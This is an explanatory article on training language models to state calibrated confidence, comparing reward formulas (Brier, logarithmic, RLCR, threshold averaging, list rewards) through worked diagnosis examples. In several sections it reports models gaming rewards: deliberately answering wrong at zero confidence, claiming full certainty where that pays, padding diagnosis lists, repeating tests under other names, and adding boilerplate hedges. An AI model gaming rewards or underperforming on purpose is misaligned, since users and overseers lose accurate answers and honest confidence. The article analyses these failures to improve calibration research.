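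A single penalty for wrong answers suits factual questions better than it suits the breathless patient's diagnosis. "There is no embolism" is right for 78% of such patients, so it passes the 75% threshold and earns 0.78 − 0.22 × 3 = 0.12 on average. But a doctor who acted on it would send home 22 people with clots out of every 100. In the earlier figures, an untreated clot did nine times as much harm as an unnecessary anticoagulant, so the penalty should depend on which error the model makes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the right penalty varies with the question and the user, and present stated thresholds as a practical compromise.

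A threshold also doesn't reward the model for distinguishing between confidence levels on the same side of it. An answer with 76% confidence and one with 99% both pass, and a reader who sees only the answers can't tell which is more certain. Rewarding a stated probability requires a different kind of score.

### Scores that favour the true probability

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score has this property. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected Brier score is

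p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared gap is smallest when q equals p. Lower Brier scores are better, so honestly reporting p gives the best expected score.

Small changes to the scoring formula can make exaggeration score better than honesty. Suppose a developer penalizes the absolute difference between the reported confidence and the outcome instead of the squared difference. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100% gives only 0.30, so the model does better by overstating its confidence.

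ConfTuner, the training method that reduced several small models' calibration errors, adapts the Brier score to the way language models write numbers. Before writing a confidence figure, a model assigns a probability to each possible figure from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the Brier score each figure would receive and averages the scores, weighted by those probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write "90%" or "20%", the average is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.425. Training then shifts the probabilities to reduce this average. Li and colleagues prove that a model does best by always writing the available figure closest to its true chance of being right.

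The calibration error of a third small model, Ministral-8B, fell from 0.68 to 0.10 on the kind of question used in training. Qwen2.5-7B's error on school mathematics was about 0.13 before and after training. ConfTuner scores the confidence attached to an answer the model has already written, so the model can't improve its score by writing a worse answer. A single reward for both the answer and the confidence can make a worse answer score better.

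### Correctness minus the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses this reward:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². Using the expected Brier score above, the expected reward is

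p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

An honest report makes the squared gap zero, so it earns p². The table shows expected rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

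Because p² rises with p, the model also earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer given with an honest confidence of 70% earns 0.49 on average, and one given with an honest confidence of 20% earns 0.04.

The formula would also encourage a model to gather evidence, if the model were able to. A model asked whether the breathless patient has an embolism does best to answer "no, at 78%", which earns 0.78² = 0.61 on average. If it could order the CT scan first, it would end up either 85% confident that the patient has an embolism or 95% confident that the patient doesn't, and its average reward would rise to about 0.87. But the formula doesn't include the cost of tests, so a developer would have to subtract that cost from the reward to keep the model from ordering every available scan.

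Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the evidence was often insufficient. They tested the models on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

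| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Average accuracy elsewhere | Average ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model rating its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the right-or-wrong reward, but its accuracy was about one percentage point lower. On the other datasets, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than before training. RLCR improved it, but still left a large average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy. The model could also give high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

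Training on mathematics had similar results. The calibration error on mathematical questions was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward, at almost equal accuracy. On other subjects, the errors were 0.25 and 0.49. First training the model on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis lowered RLCR's error on other subjects to 0.18, but its accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The reward seems to matter more than telling the model to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded only for correct answers to analyse its uncertainty, its HotpotQA error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing the analysis.

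In diagnosis, the confidence RLCR teaches would depend on the mix of training cases, as sampled step labels do. If half of the training patients with a positive D-dimer had an embolism, RLCR would train a model to assign a 50% probability of embolism after a positive result, even in an emergency department where the true figure is 22%.

### When a wrong answer pays better

RLCR needs both parts of its reward. Under the Brier score alone, a model that reports 70% confidence in an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.21. A model that deliberately writes nonsense and reports 0% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but it earns 0, the highest possible reward.

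Adding 1 point for correctness doesn't always remove the problem. The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, gives ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no lower limit and can outweigh the point for correctness. The table gives the expected reward for an honest answer under four formulas. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence at or near zero gets about 0 under all of them, so a negative number in the table means that answering wrong on purpose gets a higher reward.

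| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier score alone | Correctness and twice the Brier score | Correctness and logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.31 |

With the logarithmic score, giving up gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. With a doubled Brier penalty, the threshold is 50%.

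In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, set out general conditions for avoiding this. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Writing f′ and g′ for their slopes, the conditions are:

- f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c at every confidence between 0 and 1, and this shared value is never positive;
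- as confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If an answer has probability p of being right, raising the stated confidence c slightly increases the reward when the answer is right and reduces it when the answer is wrong. The equation makes the expected gain and loss balance exactly at c = p. If the shared value is always negative, this honest report has a higher expected reward than any other. The condition at zero confidence ensures that an honest model's expected reward never falls as its chance of being right rises.

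For RLCR, the reward's slope is 2(1 − c) for right answers and −2c for wrong ones, so both sides of the equation equal −2. Both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. The Brier score alone has the same slopes, but at zero confidence it gives a right answer −1 and a wrong one 0, so it fails the second condition. The ordinary right-or-wrong reward passes only weakly, because the reported confidence doesn't change the reward.

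Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards. The table shows its accuracy after training on three datasets: reading questions with some paragraphs removed, a broad set of math problems called BigMath, and a harder set called DeepMath.

| Reward | Reading, easy | Reading, hard | BigMath, easy | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 95.4% | 53.1% |
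| RLCR's formula | 63.2% | 20.3% | 95.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results mostly match the arithmetic. On easy BigMath problems, the model was nearly always right, so honest answers scored higher under every reward that included correctness. On the reading questions, doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some of the models wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 on questions they could have learned to answer.

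The arithmetic doesn't fully explain the collapse on DeepMath, since a trained model should have had a better than even chance on some of those problems. Perhaps the model learned to give up early on, when it was usually wrong, and then had no right answers to learn from.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training either. Tan and colleagues designed a reward that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It satisfies both conditions and penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, claiming 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 compared with an honest report, while claiming 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, either claim lowers it by 0.04. A hospital might well prefer Tan and colleagues' reward, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems fell to 33.1% with it, compared with 51.1% with RLCR.

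The logarithmic score can also be made safe by giving it a smaller weight and limiting how close the model's stated confidence can get to 0 or 100%. With the smaller weight, Tan and colleagues found no sign of deliberate wrong answers.

### A bonus that favours certainty

A reward that encourages right answers can also encourage false certainty. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check whether a source document supports a claim. The model outputs its evidence, its reasoning, a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward's calibration term adds 0.15 × confidence if the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10 × confidence if it is wrong.

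For a verdict with probability p of being right, this term is worth on average

confidence × [0.15p − 0.10(1 − p)] = confidence × (0.25p − 0.10)

When p is above 0.4, the bracket is positive, so more confidence always earns more. At p = 0.7, reporting an honest 70% earns 0.7 × 0.075 = 0.053, while claiming 100% earns 0.075. When p is below 0.4, the best report is zero. Reporting 70%, or any other figure between zero and 100%, is therefore never the best choice.

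SEVA's verifier also chooses between only two verdicts. A model that picks the more probable one has at least a 0.5 chance of being right, which is above 0.4, so it would get the most reward by claiming full confidence in every verdict. Yuan and colleagues describe the term as rewarding calibrated correctness, but it gives the model an incentive to ignore calibration.

The term is a small part of the whole reward, which can reach 1.28, so a model might not learn to exploit it fully. Still, it could easily be replaced with RLCR's reward multiplied by 0.15, which gives 0.15 × (2c − c²) for a right verdict and −0.15 × c² for a wrong one. The maximum bonus would stay the same, and reporting confidence honestly would earn the highest expected reward.

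### Averaging over thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried Kalai's penalty directly. They chose a random threshold for each training question, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The model largely ignored the threshold. It declined too many questions when errors carried no penalty, and was still overconfident at the highest threshold.

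They then had the model state a confidence, c, and calculated the reward it would have received at every threshold, t. To keep the rewards bounded, they rescaled them to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. A model that states 70% confidence counts as answering at every threshold up to 0.7 and abstaining above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. At 70%, these are 0.91 and −0.49, the same as in RLCR.

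Kalai's penalties and RLCR's reward are therefore closely related. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is an average of this kind, with some thresholds weighted more heavily than others, plus a fixed amount for right answers and an equal or smaller one for wrong answers. A developer can choose a suitable reward by deciding which thresholds matter most.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a reward averaged over all thresholds. They measured calibration with smoothed expected calibration error (ECE) and reported AUROC, the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one.

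| Test | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Right-or-wrong reward | 70.5% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| AIME 2024 | Averaged thresholds | 75.5% | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| BeyondAIME, harder problems | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| BeyondAIME, harder problems | Averaged thresholds | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA, factual questions | Before training | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
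| SimpleQA, factual questions | Averaged thresholds | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |

On BeyondAIME, the trained model separated its right and wrong answers better than the much larger GPT-5, which had an AUROC of 0.71, although GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems. This skill partly carried over to factual questions, which the model had not trained on. Wu and colleagues call its calibration there comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its calibration error was 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 and well above Grok 4's 0.31. The model is still a poor source of facts because it answered only 6% of these questions correctly and overestimated its accuracy by dozens of percentage points.

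### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, asked models for two figures: a, the confidence in the answer, and r, the confidence that the reasoning is correct. They added a term to each half of RLCR's reward:

reward if right = 1 − (1 − a)² − w₁(a − r)²

reward if wrong = −a² − w₂r²

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the strength of the new terms. The model loses points for a difference between its two figures when its answer is right, and for confidence in its reasoning when the answer is wrong.

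Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with each reward, then tested it on mathematics and on six other collections.

| Reward | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Behavioural calibration | 66.0% | 0.17 | 51.4% | 0.31 |
| RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

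RL-ARC had the best calibration in both settings, though its lead over RLCR in mathematics was tiny. "Behavioural calibration" is a version of Wu and colleagues' approach that combines confidence figures from throughout the reasoning.

Part of the gain may come from a general push towards lower confidence. With both new terms active, a model no longer gets the highest reward by stating its true confidence. If both weights were 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right would get the highest reward by stating about 63% for its answer and 44% for its reasoning. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, so lowering every figure would improve their calibration there even if they became no better at recognising their mistakes. The results for the older Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation. On unfamiliar subjects, its calibration error was 0.16 with RL-ARC and 0.20 with RLCR, but its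 AUROC was 0.54 with both, barely better than chance. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC did improve, from 0.66 to 0.69, so lower confidence probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

Lee and Lee also tested the two terms separately on Qwen2.5-7B. The penalty for wrong answers accounted for all the improvement in calibration, and without it the calibration error was 0.21. The term for right answers slightly improved accuracy.

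### The steps before the answer

RL-ARC has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, but nobody checks that reasoning during training. The reward only compares the stated confidence with whether the final answer is correct. When a faulty argument happens to reach the right answer, the model gets the highest reward by claiming complete confidence in it, and any confidence in sound reasoning that leads to a wrong answer lowers the reward.

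Wu and colleagues tried to obtain a confidence for each claim in a solution, again using only the final answer as feedback. They combined the claims' figures into one and rewarded that. One version multiplied the figures, so a wrong solution with ten claims at 80% each would have a suitably low combined confidence of 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, even though every individual figure was high. Another version used the lowest figure, so the model had to give at least one claim 11% to reach the same combined confidence, which encouraged it to locate the weak point. When GPT-5 judged the claims individually, the AUROC was 0.62 before training, 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the lowest figure.

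Those claims come from the finished solution. Wu and colleagues left out the longer reasoning that precedes it because it is unclear what a confidence figure there should mean. For example, correctly identifying an earlier mistake is a good step, but it lowers the chance that the solution will succeed.

The same difficulty appeared in a second network, called a critic, which learns during training to predict whether the final answer will be right. The critic was well calibrated on whole answers, with a calibration error of 0.06 on BeyondAIME. Within a solution, however, its estimate fell when the model detected a contradiction, not at the earlier step that had caused it. A developer who used the critic to grade steps would therefore penalise the model for finding its mistake rather than for making it.

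SEVA's reward includes the reasoning steps, with 60 per cent of its main weight going to how well the model matches claims to the source text and justifies each judgment. Good reasoning with a wrong verdict gets a reward of about 0.63, while poor reasoning with a right verdict gets about 0.28. But SEVA's verifier works with a document that either supports a claim or doesn't, so the steps are easier to score than those in an inference from a blood test.

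Suppose two models both answer "embolism" with 22% confidence. One multiplied the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, while the other called the D-dimer result meaningless and added seven percentage points because the patient looked frightened. RLCR would reward both equally, whether or not the scan showed a clot.

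## How can a reward cover several diagnoses and the steps between?

A reward can cover several diagnoses by scoring a list of answers, each with its own confidence. A small model trained this way listed more correct diagnoses, but its first choice was right less often. Rewarding the steps in between is harder, because no record shows what the probability should have been halfway through one patient's diagnosis. Developers can score these probabilities across many patients, or have a judge check each step against written criteria. Models can learn to score well under either method without reasoning well.

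### Scoring a whole list

RLCR gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, but it scores only one answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended it to lists. Their model reasons once, then gives a fixed number of different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is

reward = number of correct answers − average of (confidence − correctness)²

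where correctness is again 1 or 0. Suppose the model lists three diagnoses for the breathless patient after the positive D-dimer.

| Diagnosis | Confidence | Squared error if only the embolism is correct | Squared error if all three are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Heart failure | 25% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 22% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Reward | | 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 | 3 − 0.51 = 2.49 |

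The last column matters because DDXPlus, the medical dataset in the study, uses a differential diagnosis as the answer key for each patient. One patient who is coughing up blood has nine correct answers, including pneumonia, tuberculosis, angina and acid reflux. A confidence trained on this key estimates the chance that a diagnosis belongs on the list, not the chance that the patient has the disease. If an embolism belonged on the list for nearly every patient like the breathless one, the reward would favour a confidence of nearly 100%, although only 22% of those patients have an embolism.

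Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 DDXPlus cases to give three diagnoses at a time. They compared it with a model trained by ordinary RLCR, which they either ran three times per case or asked for three answers.

| | Correct diagnoses per set | First choice correct | Length in tokens (word fragments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer RLCR, run three times | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| Single-answer RLCR, asked for three | 0.49 | 32% | 703 |
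| Multi-answer RLCR | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |

The paper's formula defines the first measure as a share of the three answers, but scores on its programming task exceed 1, so the figures are probably counts. If so, even the best model averaged fewer than one correct diagnosis among its three answers. The scoring required names to match exactly, so it may have rejected some reasonable answers.

The multi-answer model's first choice was right for 12 fewer patients in every 100, possibly because the reward counts a correct diagnosis equally wherever it appears, so the model gains nothing by putting the best one first. On the programming task, the first answer was right 48% of the time with multi-answer training and 27% without, so the loss isn't inevitable. The fuller list may be worth the loss to a doctor deciding what to rule out, but it isn't worth it to someone who reads only the first diagnosis.

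Fixing the length of the list also causes problems. A model that must name three diagnoses has to add two weak ones after a positive scan, but has to leave two out for a newly arrived patient, who may have five serious possibilities. The model also tended to make its confidences add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a disease it hasn't listed. On reading questions with missing paragraphs, where fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer, the calibration error of its first choice was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) instead has the model spread its confidence over the possible answers without fixing their number. For diagnosis, an entry for "something else" would leave room for unlisted diseases.

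### A reward for short, ordered lists

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, let the length vary and reward a high position. If the correct diagnosis is in position i, the model earns

e^(−i/τ) / (sum of e^(−j/τ) over every position j in the list)

The setting τ controls how quickly the reward falls from one position to the next. At 0.8, the value used before test results arrived, a correct diagnosis in a three-item list earns 0.73 in first place, 0.21 in second and 0.06 in third. If it is the only diagnosis listed, it earns 1.

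By itself, this formula would encourage premature closure. The rewards for the positions always add up to 1, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the probabilities of the listed diseases. That average can't exceed the highest of those probabilities, so the model does best by listing only the most likely disease. With pneumonia at 40%, heart failure at 25% and an embolism at 22%, the expected reward is 0.36 for the full list and 0.40 for "pneumonia" alone.

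Hua and colleagues also add a bonus of 0.1 when the model requests tests that can distinguish between its candidate diagnoses. If the judge gives this bonus only to lists with more than one diagnosis, it more than makes up for the 0.04 that the longer list loses. Whether the model keeps an embolism on its list then depends on a small bonus and on how the judge applies it.

### Confidence for each sentence

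A diagnosis also contains many claims before the final list, and they deserve different degrees of confidence. In *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long factual answer. A second model checks each sentence against web pages or Wikipedia and scores its accuracy. The reward is a version of the logarithmic score, averaged over the sentences, so it penalizes a false sentence far more when the model gave it high confidence.

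On biographies, which the model had not trained on, prompting alone gave a calibration error of 0.24 and a rank correlation of only 0.01 between confidence and accuracy. One version of the training reduced the error to 0.11 and raised the correlation to 0.69, and another reached 0.06 and 0.67. The training also rewarded informative answers, since a model could otherwise have improved its score by writing only safe, empty sentences. Length and accuracy stayed about the same.

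Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, found that one reward for both accuracy and confidence can fail when an answer contains many claims. As their model improved, most of its claims became correct, and it learned to be confident about everything, with about 95% of its confidence scores above 0.9. The training algorithm also compares whole answers, so differences in the claims hide differences in how well the model states its confidence.

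To address this, they trained confidence separately. They took the model's answers, had another model correct only the confidences and the reasoning about them, and trained the first model to prefer the corrected versions. They then rewarded accurate claims without letting that reward alter the confidence figures. On one set of questions, this modestly improved the chance that a correct claim received higher confidence than a wrong one, from 0.62 with the joint reward to 0.67.

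### A probability without an answer key

These methods depend on an answer someone can look up, such as a birth date. No source gives the right probability for the breathless patient after the blood test, and one patient's scan can't show whether 22% was correct.

One way around this is to estimate the answer by simulation. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, stop a model partway through a problem, have it answer several times, and count how often it is right. They reward the model for a larger gap in confidence between promising and unpromising points in the same chain. On a mathematics contest, their method had a calibration error of 0.06, compared with 0.24 for RLCR, and similar accuracy. In medicine, this target would have the same flaw as sampled step labels, which can favour a lucky guess.

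Real patients provide a better target if there are enough of them. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the hospital records of 2,400 people with appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. After each test result, the model gives its current leading diagnosis and its confidence, and a logarithmic score compares both with the final diagnosis. Over many patients with similar findings, the model's average score is highest when its confidence matches how often that diagnosis proves right.

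Training reduced the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.037, and the share of correct leading diagnoses rose from 75.7% to 81.9%. The task was easier than real practice in one respect, because every patient had one of four diseases known in advance. As with RLCR, the learned confidences depend on the mix of training cases.

When there are too few similar patients, a panel of experts could judge each change of belief, as in the script concordance test. That would be expensive, and the panel's mistakes would become part of the target. Neither method checks how the model arrived at its number.

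### Rubrics and developers' own standards

A rubric can reward the reasoning itself. It lists criteria for a particular case, such as "asks how long the symptoms have lasted", and assigns points to each. A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria a reply meets, and training uses the total as the reward. Some criteria carry negative points, so a reply's total can fall below zero. Handler and colleagues report average scores of −10.3% for Grok 3 and −8.4% for DeepSeek R1 on HealthBench's unsafe requests.

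Rubrics can detect changes that an answer key would miss. Grok 3's reply to the patient with hand tremors scored 0.08 when it gave a long list of causes. With the safety prompt, the reply mentioned possible causes briefly, put seeing a doctor first and explained when to seek emergency care, and it scored 0.75.

HealthBench separates reducible uncertainty, which more information could resolve, from irreducible uncertainty, which it could not. In a good reply, the model seeks the missing information in the first case and states the doubt plainly in the second. The breathless patient's case involves both, since a scan could show whether there is a clot but not whether treating a tiny one would help. A rubric that gave the same credit for any hedge would not distinguish between the two.

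Published guidelines can supply criteria too. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) describes a model trained to recommend scans in line with the American College of Radiology's appropriateness criteria. Like Med-PRM's guideline checks, these criteria don't depend on the scan's result.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a guide to how its models should behave, has ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Used for grading, this order would reward lucky confident guesses, as any outcome score does. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence, and generally to avoid deliberate vagueness. That is closer to a standard for steps, but a grader would still need to work out how much confidence the evidence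 justified.

### How models could game these rewards

A model could satisfy a criterion such as "expresses uncertainty" by adding "we cannot exclude other causes" to every reply. Scoring numerical confidence by its squared error makes this harder but doesn't fully prevent it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that trained models' written confidences, including RLCR's, cluster at the same few values for right and wrong answers. It proposes computing the confidence directly instead of having the model write a number, which gave the best accuracy and calibration among the methods compared, in mathematics and programming. For verbal hedges, a judge could give credit only if a negative D-dimer would have required different wording.

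Hua and colleagues found that models padded their lists with rare diseases in every case, and that the judge accepted vague diagnoses because they matched many diseases. Their reward formula barely discourages padding, since adding a fourth diagnosis lowers the reward for a correct first choice only from 0.73 to 0.72. They therefore subtract 0.3 when a diagnosis contradicts the facts, such as one impossible for the patient's sex. They also compare each diagnosis with similar diseases considered and rejected in the original case report. A label that fits most of those diseases, as "lung disease" might, counts as too vague. Their small model included the right diagnosis more often than much larger ones, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

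Liu and Wang instead subtract a fixed 0.6 points for each claim and add 1 point if it is correct, so a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. Raising the deduction to 1 made the model too cautious, and it left out more correct facts. A fixed deduction of 0.6 would be dangerous in a differential diagnosis, because it would lead the model to leave out the embolism, which has a 22% probability. The deduction should be lower for diseases that do great harm if missed, just as the treatment threshold is.

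A subtler problem is that a model might write "pneumonia and heart failure are also possible" and then reason as if they weren't. A rubric could give credit only when the model names a finding that counts for or against the alternative, or a test that would confirm it or rule it out. Hua and colleagues' bonus for tests that separate the candidates works this way, as do VeriDx's obligations to check similar conditions. Hua and colleagues' bonus is part of a larger reward, so the system's overall performance is weak evidence that the bonus stops models from listing alternatives they don't consider. A model might also learn to attach a standard set of tests to every list.

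That would add to the problem of needless tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* cites estimates that 20–50% of CT scans in the United States are unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues count an abdominal MRI for a clear-cut case of appendicitis as a faulty step. The most direct remedy is to charge for tests. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues did so, the average cost per patient fell from $1,428 to $1,296, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.3%. But a model trained to diagnose from every available result reached 92.8%, at a cost of $3,793.

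*MedAction* (2026) credits a test only if the model's working diagnosis is at least as close to the true one afterward as it was before. During training, the model sometimes ordered the same test again under another name, so the developers added a penalty for repeats. The credit still depends partly on luck, because a scan that missed a clot would count against the request for it, even if the request was sensible.

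### Two answers about the breathless patient

The example below combines an outcome score, a confidence score and a step score. The weights are arbitrary, and both answers are given right after the positive D-dimer result.

- **Hasty answer:** "The D-dimer is positive, so this is an embolism. I am 95% sure, and no scan is needed."
- **Careful answer:** "The positive D-dimer raises the chance of an embolism from 15% to about 22%. I am 78% sure there isn't one, but pneumonia and heart failure also fit, and a scan would show whether there is a clot."

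The outcome score is 1 if the favoured answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The confidence score subtracts the squared error. A judge who doesn't know the outcome scores the steps, giving a quarter of a point each for reporting the result correctly, updating the probability by the right amount, keeping the serious alternatives open and choosing a justified next action. The hasty answer meets only the first of these criteria, and the careful one meets all four.

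| Patient | Answer | Outcome | Confidence | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an embolism | Hasty | 1 | −0.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Has an embolism | Careful | 0 | −0.61 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Has no embolism | Hasty | 0 | −0.90 | 0.25 | −0.65 |
| Has no embolism | Careful | 1 | −0.05 | 1 | 1.95 |

Over many such patients, 22% of whom have an embolism, the careful answer averages 1.61 and the hasty one −0.23. But the hasty answer still scores higher for a patient who does have an embolism. For the careful answer to score higher for every patient, a developer would have to multiply the step score by more than about 2.1. The reward would then depend mainly on the judge, and a model would gain more by learning to produce whatever the judge scores highly.
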